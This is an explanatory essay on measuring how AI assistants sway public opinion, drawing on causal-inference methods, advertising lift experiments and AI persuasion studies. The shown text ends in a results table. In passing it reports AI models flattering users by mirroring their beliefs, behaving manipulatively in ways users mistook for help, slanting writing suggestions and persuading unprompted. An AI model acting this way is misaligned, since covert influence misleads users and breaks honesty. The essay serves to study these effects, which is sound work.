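# Measuring how AI assistants influence public opinion when much of the influence cannot be observed

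## What is to be measured and which parts of it are hidden

AI assistants are general-purpose conversational AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that people use for their own purposes. Some of those purposes involve public questions, such as whether a policy works or what a party stands for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, says that hundreds of millions of people encounter AI-generated content every day, but describes the evidence on how well such content persuades people outside experiments as limited. The evidence is limited partly because outsiders cannot observe most of the steps between an assistant's answer and a changed opinion or a vote.

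### One case from start to finish

Ruth, a hypothetical voter, lives in a city that is about to hold a referendum on charging drivers to enter the centre. She leans against the charge and would put herself at 35 on a scale from 0 (strongly opposed) to 100 (strongly in favour). One evening she asks an assistant what the charge would cost someone with her commute. In its answer, the assistant mentions in passing that the revenue would pay for more frequent buses, which she had not known. She ends the conversation at 42, still opposed but less sure.

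The next day her relatives argue about the charge in the family's WhatsApp group. Ruth asks the assistant to put the point about buses into two friendly sentences and pastes them into the chat. Her cousin Paul, who has never used an AI assistant, reads the message and does not reply, but he moves from 44 to 56. Three weeks later he votes yes, when he would otherwise have voted no. Ruth votes no, as she would have anyway.

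Ruth can see her conversation with the assistant, and usually so can the company that runs it. According to heise online's *Confer*, a news report on a privacy-focused chatbot, conversations with the common chatbots sit on the providers' servers without end-to-end encryption, so OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can read them if necessary. Incognito Chat, a mode of Meta's assistant launched in May 2026, is an exception. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), the processing happens in a secure environment that Meta cannot see into, and the conversations disappear by default. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* lists as an open question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI will follow.

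An outside researcher can't see the conversation unless Ruth shares a transcript or the provider grants access. European law may soon change this for some researchers. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, which include assessing risks to electoral processes (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vetted researchers will then be able to request data for work on such risks, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. But the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and they consider it unsettled how far the duties apply to ordinary chat. A pollster can ask Ruth whether she uses AI for political questions,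 but she may well say no because she asked about her commute.

Nobody directly observes the assistant changing Ruth's mind. The provider has a transcript of what she typed, but "thanks, that helps" is compatible with any opinion. A pollster who interviewed her before and after would find the move from 35 to 42 but not its cause. Ruth herself may not notice the change. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, points out that in routine use beliefs may shift gradually over many turns, with no overt attempt at persuasion. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) cites user research in which people mistook some manipulative chatbot behaviour for ordinary assistance.

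Ruth also sent the relatives two sentences about buses that the assistant had drafted, presenting them as her own. The provider has the sentences but does not know whether she sent them, or to whom, and the relatives do not know that the assistant wrote them. Drafting help can also influence the writer. *When History Overrides Intent* summarises research in which opinionated writing help changed both what people wrote and what they thought afterwards. In one writing experiment listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, fewer than 30% of participants noticed the slant in the AI's suggestions.

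The family chat is an example of private sharing, which means passing content on through channels that outsiders cannot observe, such as messaging apps, email and conversation. Cross-Border Data Forum notes that Meta cannot read the messages users send each other on WhatsApp, even though it runs the service. If Ruth had made her point over dinner instead, there would be no written record of it.

The last thing to measure is the later act, which here is a vote, and ballots are secret by design. An exit pollster could ask Paul how he voted and why, and Paul would truthfully say that he likes the idea of better buses. He can't mention the assistant because he doesn't know that it played a part. Other acts, such as purchases, leave better records, but a shop holds those records under the name of someone who doesn't appear in any AI provider's logs.

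### Cause and comparison

An investigator who had the transcript, the family chat and both ballots would know that Ruth talked to an assistant, that Paul read her message and that he voted yes. The investigator still would not know whether Paul would otherwise have voted no, and the claim of influence depends on that.

The counterfactual is what the same people would have thought or done without the exposure. Exposure means contact with the thing whose effect is in question, such as seeing an advertisement or discussing a policy with an assistant. Having the app on one's phone does not count. No one can observe the counterfactual, because each person votes only once in an election, either after exposure or without it. *Estimating Total Treatment Effect in Randomized Experiments with Unknown Network Structure* (Yu, Airoldi and colleagues, 2022) defines a potential outcome for each person under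 every possible assignment of a treatment, and researchers observe only the outcome under the assignment that took place.

An estimate therefore needs a stand-in for the missing outcome, and a poor stand-in makes the estimate wrong. If support for the charge averages 55 among residents who discussed it with an assistant and 45 among everyone else, the conversations might explain the gap. But assistant users might live nearer the centre, where fewer people drive, and the gap might have existed before the conversations. That would be selection bias, the error that arises when exposed people differed from unexposed people before the exposure. Comparing Ruth with her earlier self avoids that problem, but a bus strike in the same week could also have changed her view.

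The standard remedy is to decide randomly who gets the exposure. The two groups then start out alike on average, in their addresses and in every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure, so the unexposed group supplies the counterfactual. Advertising researchers faced the same problem before AI assistants were widely used, and they have compared estimates made with and without random assignment.

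Randomization alone does not account for spillovers such as Paul's vote, in which one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a campaign for masks in a pandemic. An elderly man sees a banner and starts to wear a mask, and friends who never saw the banner do the same. Spillovers can also run against the direct effect, as when a teenager notices him, decides that masks are for old people and leaves hers off.

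### A conversation, access and deployment

The question "How much does this assistant influence opinion?" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from people answering one version with evidence about another.

It can refer to the effect of one conversation: what a discussion does to the person who has it, compared with the same person not having it. For Ruth this is +7. Even here there is a complication, which Fresh and Shin (2026) set out in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* A researcher can randomize who gets an assignment to talk, and the effect of the assignment is

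E[Y(z) − Y(z′)],

the average difference in the later opinion Y between an assignment z ("discuss the charge") and an assignment z′ ("discuss holidays"). The conversation that follows is the joint product of the participant and the machine. Fresh and Shin imagine a chatbot with instructions to be uncivil. A therapist steers it back towards civility, while an internet troll replies with an insult and the exchange escalates. Both had the same assignment and ended up in very different conversations, for reasons that probably also bear on their politics. So selection bias returns as soon as anyone compares the uncivil conversations with the civil ones. Without further assumptions, a randomized study yields the effect of the assignment. Fresh and Shin also separate out the effect of deploying one system rather than another. A developer choosing between two versions of an assistant needs that number,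 but it leaves open what either version does compared with no assistant at all.

The question can also refer to the effect of having access to an assistant for some period, whether or not people use it. Many people with access will never bring up the charge. If one in twenty does, and each of them moves by seven points, the average effect of access is 0.35 points. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. The effect of access also includes the effects of repeated conversations, forgetting, and whatever the assistant replaced. Without the assistant, Ruth might have read about the buses through a web search, in which case the assistant's own contribution would be close to zero. When researchers assign access at random and compare the groups as assigned, whether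 or not each person was exposed, they are estimating an intention-to-treat effect.

Finally, there is the total effect of deployment: the difference in a population's average outcome between everyone having the treatment and no one having it, spillovers included. In the model that Yu and colleagues use, each person i has a direct effect βᵢ from their own treatment, and γₖᵢ stands for the effect of person k's treatment on person i. For n people,

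total effect = (1/n) × (Σ βᵢ + Σ γₖᵢ).

The four people in Ruth's family chat can serve as the population. All of them have access to an assistant, but only Ruth uses it, so the direct effect is 7 points for her and 0 for the others. Her message moves Paul up by 12 points and her sister up by 2, but moves her uncle, who dislikes lectures, down by 3. The average effect is 4.5 points, with 7/4 = 1.75 from direct effects and 11/4 = 2.75 from spillovers, so more than half of it comes from people who never used the assistant.

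In votes the split is starker. Paul's twelve points carried him across the middle of the scale and Ruth's seven did not, so the direct effect is no votes and the spillover is one. (The neat addition breaks down for votes in general. Yu and colleagues note that their model does not suit yes-or-no outcomes, or influence that saturates, as when a fifth relative repeats an argument everyone has already heard.)

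Suppose Ruth joins a well-run experiment in which researchers recruit several thousand strangers, randomly assign half to discuss the charge and half to discuss holidays, and measure opinions straight afterwards. If the other participants resemble Ruth, the experiment correctly finds an effect of seven points. But the measurement ends before the family chat begins, and Paul is not in the sample. Researchers cannot calculate the family's 4.5 from the seven, because the data don't show who talks to whom, what they pass on or how their relatives respond.

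A larger sample of the same kind would not help. Fresh and Shin list "no interference" among the assumptions behind the assignment effect, meaning that each participant's outcome must depend only on that participant's own assignment. Recruiting strangers makes this plausible but excludes their relatives. Where the assumption fails, even the simple comparison gives a wrong estimate. If the researchers had recruited both cousins, with Ruth in the discussion group and Paul in the holiday group, and measured them again after the referendum, Ruth would have moved by 7 and Paul by 12. The effect of discussing the charge, estimated from these two people, would have been 7 − 12 = −5.

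### Average change and individual change

All of these quantities are averages, and an average can stay the same while individual opinions change. Suppose half of the city's residents are at 35 and half at 65. An assistant that makes everyone a little surer of their view moves them to 30 and 70, while one that makes everyone a little less sure moves them to 40 and 60. The average is 50 in every case, but the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary, rises from 15 to 20 with the reinforcing assistant and falls from 15 to 10 with the moderating one. A council would find it much harder to reach a compromise on the charge in the first case than in the second, and the average would not show this difference.

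One worry is that AI assistants may reinforce users' existing beliefs. *The AI's Poker Face* cites earlier research in which models mirrored users' stated beliefs or affirmed them too much, but in its own experiment this flattery did not affect how opinions changed.

Counting the people who switched sides would not reveal the difference between the two cities either, since nobody in either city crossed 50. Such a count would also record Ruth as unmoved. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) criticises most existing studies for using a yes-or-no measure of influence, which overlooks firmer convictions, weaker doubts and small shifts that may add up.

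It makes sense to report the average change, the change in spread and the typical size of individual movements separately, as *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) does. People give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, so only a comparison group can show how much individual movement would have occurred anyway. Even then, no experiment can measure the effect on a particular person. It can show that opponents as a group became more opposed, but not which of them would have done so anyway.

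### Influence without an instruction to persuade

Ruth asked her assistant about costs and the buses came up, although nobody had told the assistant to persuade her. This differs from persuasion on instruction, where someone prompts or trains a system to move people towards a position. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) notes that earlier work on models persuading people into harmful beliefs focused on misuse, where a bad actor asks the model to persuade. The paper examines when models persuade unprompted.

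When evaluating a deployed assistant, it matters whether the test instructed it to persuade. A test with such instructions measures what the assistant can do when someone wants it to persuade. The effect of everyday use depends on which facts its answers include and omit, how they present those facts, and what users ask. An assistant can have a large effect under instruction and a small one in ordinary use, so a small effect in ordinary use is not evidence that it would be harmless if a campaign used it.

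Influence in this sense is also broader than manipulation. Simon describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction but adds that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation in practice. If the charge would pay for more buses, Ruth was better informed afterwards, and Hewitt and colleagues would accept that such a change of view may be beneficial. If the claim was false, she was misled. The estimate includes her seven points and Paul's vote in both cases.

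## What advertising learned by checking its estimates against experiments

For decades advertisers judged their campaigns without random assignment, by counting responses or comparing people who had seen an ad with people who had not. Then platforms such as Yahoo and Facebook began running randomized experiments on millions of users. Researchers could estimate the effects of the same campaigns with the older methods and compare those estimates with the experimental results.

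### Crediting the last click

Much online advertising still relies on attribution, which credits an outcome to an exposure because a record links the two, without estimating whether the outcome would have happened anyway. A common rule is to credit the last click. If someone clicks on three ads for a pair of shoes and then buys them, the third ad gets credit for the whole sale. Lewis, Rao and Reiley explain in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* that requiring a click is appealing because a company then has to store records only for the one viewer in 500 or so who clicked on the ad, not for everyone who saw it. Other rules split the credit, for instance giving 40% each to the first and last ads and the remaining 20% to any in between. These percentages are conventions and aren't based on what the buyer would have done without the ads.

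Last-click attribution can give an ad too much credit or too little. People who search for "ebay shoes" are probably on their way to eBay already, so an eBay ad at the top of the results gets credit for sales that would have happened without it. Economists at eBay tested this by switching search ads off and estimated that the company had been wasting tens of millions of dollars a year.

Estimates of advertising's effect can also be too low. Researchers matched about 1.6 million customers of a large North American retailer to their Yahoo accounts and randomly kept 19% of them from seeing the retailer's ads on Yahoo. They estimated that 93% of the extra sales took place in physical shops, and that 78% came from people who saw the ads but never clicked. Counting only online purchases that followed a click would have missed nearly all of the extra sales.

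### Comparing people who saw the ad with people who did not

Using a comparison group is better than counting clicks because it at least tries to estimate what people would have done without the ad. In 2008 the president of comScore, a large provider of advertising data, called it "straightforward" to find out who saw an ad and compare their purchases with those of people who did not. The president reported gains of as much as 300%. Lewis and colleagues point out that if such figures were right, companies would be advertising far too little.

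Selection bias is the likelier explanation. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) traces it to three sources. The first is activity, because people who are online a lot are more likely to see an online ad and also buy more online, while someone on holiday may do neither. The second is targeting, because the delivery system learns which users tend to buy and steers the ad towards them. The third is competition between advertisers. Platforms auction each advertising slot, so if a rival bids heavily for mothers one week, fewer mothers will see the ad.

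An ad can look more effective than it is because people who are more active online are more likely to see it and also search more. In one experiment that Lewis and colleagues describe, a national brand advertised on Yahoo's website for a single day, and searches for the brand roughly doubled among people who saw the ad. Searches also jumped in the control group, who had seen an unrelated ad, because people in both groups happened to be busy online that day and were searching for more of everything. Comparing the two groups showed that the ad had raised searches by 5.1%. Comparing the same people before and after would not have removed the error, since they were less active on the other days.

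The bias can also make an ad look less effective than it is. When the researchers in the retailer study ignored their control group and compared customers who had seen the ads with those who hadn't, the ads appeared to have reduced purchases. The apparent reduction was three times as large as the increase measured in the experiment. This happened because heavy Yahoo users, who were more likely to see the ads, bought less from this retailer whether or not they saw them.

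Analysts usually correct for this by matching each person who saw the ad with unexposed people of the same age, gender, region and so on, whose purchases serve as the counterfactual. With thousands of characteristics, exact matches don't exist, so analysts use the characteristics to estimate each person's probability of seeing the ad (the propensity score) and compare exposed and unexposed people with similar scores. This works if, among people who look alike in the data, those who saw the ad were as likely to buy without it as those who didn't see it. Analysts can't confirm this from the data, because it depends on characteristics that weren't recorded.

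### A lift study, worked through

Lift is the increase in an outcome caused by an exposure, as a percentage of what the outcome would have been without the exposure. To measure it, a platform randomly divides the target audience into a test group, whose members may see the ad, and a holdout group, whose members are not shown it. The holdout group's outcomes are used to estimate what would have happened in the test group without the ad. On Facebook, the ad still enters the auctions for holdout users, but if it wins, Facebook shows them the runner-up, so they see what they would have seen without the campaign.

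Suppose a shop runs such a study on 200,000 people, half in each group. Only 40% of the test group end up seeing the ad, because the rest are offline that week or another advertiser outbids the shop. For now, this example leaves out chance variation.

| Group | People | Buyers | Share who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test group, saw the ad | 40,000 | 640 | 1.60% |
| Test group, did not see it | 60,000 | 600 | 1.00% |
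| Whole test group | 100,000 | 1,240 | 1.24% |
| Holdout group | 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.20% |

An analyst without the holdout group would compare the 1.6% purchase rate among exposed people with the 1.0% rate among unexposed people and report a lift of 60%. Matching might improve this estimate. If the unexposed people who resemble the exposed ones in age and past purchases buy at a rate of 1.3%, the estimated lift falls to 23%. If 250 of the 640 buyers clicked on the ad just before buying, last-click attribution credits the ad with 250 sales.

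The holdout group gives a different answer. The intention-to-treat effect, which compares the groups as assigned, is 1.24 − 1.20 = 0.04 percentage points, or 40 extra buyers. Being in the test group can't have affected people who never saw the ad, so all 40 must be among the 40,000 who did. The effect on the exposed is therefore

0.04 / 0.40 = 0.1 percentage points.

Of the 640 exposed buyers, 600 would have bought anyway. Without the ad, 1.5% of the exposed people would have bought, so the lift was 0.1/1.5, or about 6.7%. The simple comparison gave nine times the true lift because it used the unexposed people's rate, 1.0%, as the counterfactual. Of the 0.6-point gap between exposed and unexposed people, 0.5 points existed before anyone saw the ad. In this example, matching raised the counterfactual estimate to 1.3%, but an analyst with only that figure could not have known that the right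 one was 1.5%.

(Reports sometimes give the lift for the whole test group instead. Here that is 0.04/1.20, or 3.3%, so it matters which one a report means.)

### Fifteen Facebook campaigns

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues did this comparison with real campaigns. They took 15 experiments that advertisers had run on Facebook in 2015. Each included between 2 million and 140 million people, and together they had 500 million user observations. The researchers set the holdout groups aside, as if each advertiser had run the campaign without an experiment, and tried to recover the experimental result with several kinds of matching and regression. The data included users' age, gender, number of friends, how often they used Facebook and on which devices, and census figures for their neighbourhoods. The data also included a score, built from thousands of behavioural variables, for how closely each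 user resembled the people who had seen the ad.

In one retailer's campaign, the methods came fairly close to the experimental result. The experiment found a lift of 73%, with a confidence interval from 49% to 103%. Simply comparing exposed and unexposed people gave 316%, and matching on age and gender reduced that to 222%. With all the data, most methods gave estimates between 74% and 100%.

In another campaign, the experiment found a lift of 2.4%, while the simple comparison gave 4,074% and the closest adjusted estimate was 1,306%. Only 6.6% of the test group had seen this ad, and Gordon and colleagues suspect that the delivery system could therefore single out the people most likely to buy. In a third campaign, the experiment again found a lift of 2.4%, but every method that used more than age and gender gave a negative estimate.

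Fourteen of the campaigns measured purchases, and in half of those the estimates were off by more than a factor of three whichever method the researchers used. Most errors were overestimates, but not all, so an analyst can't correct them by lowering every estimate. The methods did better at predicting the lift in registrations and visits to a particular page. Few people find such pages without the ad, so selection biases the estimates less.

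Before trusting a matched comparison, analysts usually check that the matched groups resemble each other on the recorded characteristics. The groups passed this check in all 15 experiments, but they also differed in ways the data didn't record, and those differences biased the estimates. To account for the error in the campaign with the 2.4% lift and the four-digit estimates, the missing information would have needed five to ten times the explanatory power of all the data the researchers had.

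### Six hundred and sixty-three more experiments

*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) used 663 experiments, chosen to represent the large ones that advertisers ran on Facebook in the United States, and more than 5,000 characteristics for each user. This answered two possible objections to the earlier evidence, that 15 hand-picked campaigns were too few and that the methods were old-fashioned.

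They tried propensity-score matching again, this time using neural networks to estimate the scores, and a newer method called double machine learning. This method trains one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict who buys, then combines the two so that small errors in either have less effect on the estimate. Each model makes predictions only for people who were not in its training data, so memorising individuals does not improve its predictions. Like matching, the method still requires that people who look alike in the data do not differ in some hidden way that affects both exposure and purchases.

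| Outcome | Median lift in the experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The medians understate the problem because overestimates and underestimates partly offset each other. The paper's 2022 manuscript, which has the same median lifts, also gives the size of the error regardless of direction. For double machine learning, the median error was 115 percentage points for early steps, 103 for middle steps and 57 for final steps. An advertiser whose campaign raised purchases by 5% could easily have received an estimate of 60%.

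Both adjustment methods still came closer to the truth than the simple comparison in roughly four out of five experiments. They were more accurate in some conditions, such as when the campaign sought new customers or when few people would have bought without the ad. But Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer found large errors even in these favourable cases.

The authors had ties to the company whose data they used. Gordon and Zettelmeyer became part-time Facebook employees to get access to the data, and Moakler works for Meta and owns its stock. Meta offers lift studies to its advertisers, so it may welcome a finding that no other method works. But it also sells the ads, and the experiments made them look much less effective than the other methods did.

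### Why so much data was not enough

Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer attributed the failure more to the data than to the models. Facebook had recorded a lot about its users but not the process that determined who saw the ad.

Two Facebook users might have identical profiles on the Sunday before an ad campaign. On Wednesday evening, one of them starts looking at running shoes. The delivery system raises its estimate of her interest, and a shoe ad wins the next auction for her attention. She sees the ad because she is about to buy shoes, but the researchers could not see this in their records. They had only the Sunday profiles and the system's estimate of her interest from the first auction in which it considered her. The two users look the same in those records, so it seems a matter of chance that only one saw the ad.

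To remove the bias, an analyst would need to reconstruct whether the ad took part in each auction, won it, and then appeared on the screen. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, each using hundreds of data points, and the researchers doubt that any platform could justify the expense of storing all that data for measurement.

If records were complete enough to explain perfectly who sees an ad, everyone with a given record would see it or nobody would, and matching could not compare exposed people with similar unexposed ones. Matching therefore needs some chance in who sees the ad. Some chance remains for now because people miss trains, scroll at different speeds and come online after an advertiser has spent its daily budget. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues expect the role of chance to shrink as targeting improves.

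### How many people an experiment needs

Random assignment removes selection bias but leaves chance variation, which is very large in advertising. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments with large American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers, to estimate return on investment, the net profit from a campaign as a percentage of its cost. The median confidence interval was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval from −40% to +65%, for example, a company could not tell whether its campaign made or lost money. They concluded that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks (one person-week is one customer observed for one week).

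An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), shows where such numbers come from. A typical campaign cost 14 cents per customer. At a 50% profit margin, it had to raise sales by 35 cents per customer to earn a 25% return. Customers spent an average of $7 over the period, but the standard deviation (SD) was $75 because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot. The effect size d, the effect divided by the SD, was 0.35/75, or about 0.0047.

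With n people in each group, the expected t-statistic (the effect divided by its standard error) is

t = √(n/2) × d.

With a million people per group, the t-statistic is 3.3, well above the conventional threshold for significance. With a hundred thousand, it falls to 1.04, and Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment of that size would miss this profitable campaign 74% of the time.

The same relation tells a researcher how many people to recruit. The threshold for a statistically significant result is normally 1.96. To have an 80% chance of passing it, the expected t must be higher by 0.84. Solving for n, and allowing for information that predicts the outcome in advance, gives

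n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − R²) / d²,

where R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the advance information explains. With no such information, the 35-cent effect needs about 720,000 people per group just to distinguish it from zero. The shop in the worked example would need about 1.2 million. With only 100,000 in each group, chance alone would typically make the numbers of buyers differ by about 49, so the 40 extra buyers could easily have been luck.

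Opinions are easier to study in this respect. Research on AI persuasion has found effects as large as 0.36 standard deviations and as small as 0.034. Detecting the larger effect takes about 121 people per group, and detecting the smaller one takes about 13,600. The required number depends on the square of the effect size, so an effect a tenth of the size needs a hundred times as many people. Surveying people before the experiment can reduce the 13,600 to 6,800 if their earlier answers explain half the variation in their later ones. In the retailer study, by contrast, adjusting for age, gender and state of residence made almost no difference to the precision.

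Low exposure raises the required sample size again. Suppose that discussing the driving charge moves people by 7 points, as it did Ruth, on a scale with an SD of 25. An experiment in which everyone in the test group has the discussion needs 200 people per group. If researchers randomize access instead, and only one person in twenty brings up the charge, as in the earlier example, the average effect shrinks to 0.35 points and the experiment needs 80,000 people per group.

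Observational data such as usage records cover far more people than any experiment, but a larger sample doesn't reduce selection bias. It only narrows the confidence interval around a biased estimate. The smaller the true effect, the less selection it takes for the bias to exceed it. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If strong targeting meant that the people who saw the ad were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than those who didn't, the selection bias would be 600 times the effect. Even a half-point difference would make the bias 30 times the effect.

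### Lift measurement in 2025 and 2026

Large platforms now treat randomized holdout groups as the standard for measuring effects. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) describes a system that divides credit among ads using both experiments and shopping records, because models trained on observational data alone might give biased estimates. It notes that two industry bodies, the Interactive Advertising Bureau and the Media Rating Council, strongly recommended randomized trials in their 2024 guidelines for retailers' advertising. According to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), Meta applies the same approach to attitudes in its Brand Lift tests, surveying users on the platform about how they see a brand.

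*Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) describes another advantage of holdout groups. An ad on one platform may prompt a purchase that another platform records as its own. Attribution then credits the wrong platform, but comparing total purchases with those of the holdout group still captures the ad's effect, whichever platform records the sale. The same advantage applies to AI assistants, whose influence often appears outside the original conversation. An experimenter who measures people's final opinions doesn't have to trace how an argument reached them.

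Companies that can't run an experiment for every campaign use past experiments to correct estimates of the other campaigns' effects or to predict those effects. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) corrects attribution figures this way and tests the corrections only on later experiments, which played no part in producing them.

Advertising has now moved into AI assistants. OpenAI began its pilot of ads in ChatGPT without clear measurement tools and added some after advertisers complained, according to AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more tools and partnerships with attribution companies.

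Some early results from ads in ChatGPT are hard to interpret. *Weight Watchers' ChatGPT Ads CPA ran 15.3% below benchmark, DV says* (Rijo, 2026) reports a measurement company's finding that Weight Watchers paid less than a benchmark for each new customer it gained through ChatGPT, and asks whether such results will come with disclosed methods. The cost per customer would also be low if the ads reached people who were about to join anyway. In *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner's finance conversions* (Constantin, 2026), Hila Gil-Dotan, chief marketing officer of BestMoney's owner, asks for "Lift, not last click".

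Even a perfect lift study of these ads would not measure the assistant's influence. Suppose campaigners for the driving charge place an ad beside Ruth's conversation, and OpenAI withholds it from a random group of users. Both groups still get the assistant's answer, including the remark about buses, so any effect of the answer on their opinions cancels out when the groups are compared.

### How far the lessons apply to AI assistants

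An auction helps decide who sees an ad, but people decide for themselves whether to discuss the driving charge with an assistant, and their reasons are likely to matter for their opinions. One person asks because a neighbour has been complaining, another because she is already wavering, and a third because he wants arguments for a view he will never give up. In the week before the vote, people will discuss the charge more with everyone, including assistants, and some would change their minds anyway. The one-day campaign on Yahoo had the same problem, because people who were more active online were more likely to see the ad and also searched more. A provider has the full transcript, which is richer in some ways than a Facebook profile, but whatever made the person ask happened before the transcript starts.

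We can't assume that errors in estimating an AI assistant's influence would be the same size as those in advertising. Advertising systems look for likely buyers, whereas in ordinary use nobody selects an assistant's users for being easy to persuade, so estimates of its influence might be less biased than estimates for ads. There is a precedent in research on job training. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde found that many observational methods failed to reproduce the results of an experiment, but newer methods later succeeded with his data, as Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues acknowledge. On the other hand, the third person in the example above would make an assistant look less influential than it is. In advertising, nobody could tell the good estimates from the bad ones until they had an experiment to compare them with, and that problem does carry over to assistants.

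Purchases are also easier to measure than opinions. Code on a shop's confirmation page reports purchases to Facebook for both the test and holdout groups, but researchers have to ask people for their opinions. If people who lose access to an assistant are annoyed and skip the final survey, the two groups may no longer be comparable, even if the researchers randomized them carefully. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues left out campaigns that measured their results with surveys, so the errors they found concern purchases, registrations and page views. Meta's Brand Lift tests, which use surveys, are a closer model for opinion research.

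Lift is a poor unit for opinions because it depends on which end of the scale is labelled 0. Ruth's move from 35 to 42 is an increase of 20%. If the scale were reversed, so that 0 meant strongly in favour and 100 meant strongly opposed, the same change would be a fall from 65 to 58, or 11%. Percentage changes make sense for things one can count, such as votes or purchases, but changes in attitudes are better reported in scale points or standard deviations.

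The hardest difference to get around may be the lack of an unexposed population. Advertising researchers have faced this problem too. In one early experiment, the ad reached 95% of all US traffic, so the researchers had to use people in other countries as the unexposed group for their observational estimate. *Close Enough?* found larger errors in campaigns that reached a larger share of their audience, probably because few unexposed people remained for comparison. OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Adults who use no assistant are becoming unusual in many places, and they probably differ from users in age, work and interest in politics.

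Some of them have also come across an assistant's arguments second-hand, as Ruth's cousin Paul did. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues avoided this problem in the 15 Facebook campaigns by picking ones that users had not shared much. An evaluator of AI assistants who picked only topics that people don't discuss with others would leave out most of politics.

A provider could still create a holdout group, for example by withholding its assistant from randomly chosen people for a month. Many of them would turn to a competitor's assistant or a search engine, though, so the study would measure what one company's product adds when people can use the alternatives. Advertisers want this kind of comparison, because they need to know what a campaign adds over whatever would have filled the ad space without it. But the effect of assistants in general could be much larger, and no single provider can measure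 it by withholding its own.

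## Experiments in which people are assigned a conversation

In these experiments, researchers assign participants a conversation with an AI, then compare their views afterward with their earlier views or with those of a control group. The researchers assign topics at random, so people's own reasons for raising a topic can't bias the comparison. In some experiments they instruct the AI to persuade, and in others it behaves more like the assistants people use every day.

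### How such an experiment runs

Most researchers recruit through companies such as Prolific, which keep pools of people who take surveys for money. In a study of the driving charge, for example, a participant might answer background questions and then rate the statement "Drivers should pay to enter the city centre" from 0 to 100. This first rating makes the estimate of the conversation's effect more precise and lets researchers check whether the groups started with similar views.

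Software then randomly assigns the participant either to discuss the charge with an AI or to a control condition. The conversation happens in a chat window and usually lasts five to fifteen minutes. The participant can't see the researchers' instructions to the AI, and can often stop after a minimum number of messages. Immediately afterwards, the participant rates the statement again. Some researchers invite people back a month or more later to rate it a third time.

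The estimated effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, usually adjusted for the first ratings. Its meaning depends on the control condition. If control participants have no conversation, the estimate includes any effect of chatting with an AI, whatever the topic. If they chat with an AI about an unrelated topic such as travel, that general effect cancels out. If they talk to an AI that argues for the other side, the estimate is the difference between two opposing effects, so it will be larger than either effect alone if each AI moves people toward its side.

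### When the AI has instructions to persuade

Five projects supply most of the evidence. The largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), collected 76,977 responses from adults in the UK, using 19 models and 707 political issues. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025), published the same day, covers experiments on national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and compared them with campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with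 ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which AI models asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions.

| Study | Control condition | Effect straight after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues | No persuasive conversation | 8.6 to 11.8 points on a 0–100 scale for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 |
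| Lin and colleagues, US presidential election | An AI arguing for the other candidate | 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale |
| Lin and colleagues, Massachusetts ballot measure | A control conversation or an AI arguing for the other side | More than 10 points on a 0–100 scale |
| Chen and colleagues, tuition for illegal immigrants | An unrelated video | 20 percentage points more people in support |
| Chen and colleagues, minimum wage | An unrelated video or a blank page | 14 percentage points more people opposed to a rise |
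| Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters | A chat about a neutral topic | About 13 points on a 0–100 scale |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | A chat about a neutral topic | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more people signing, in two studies |

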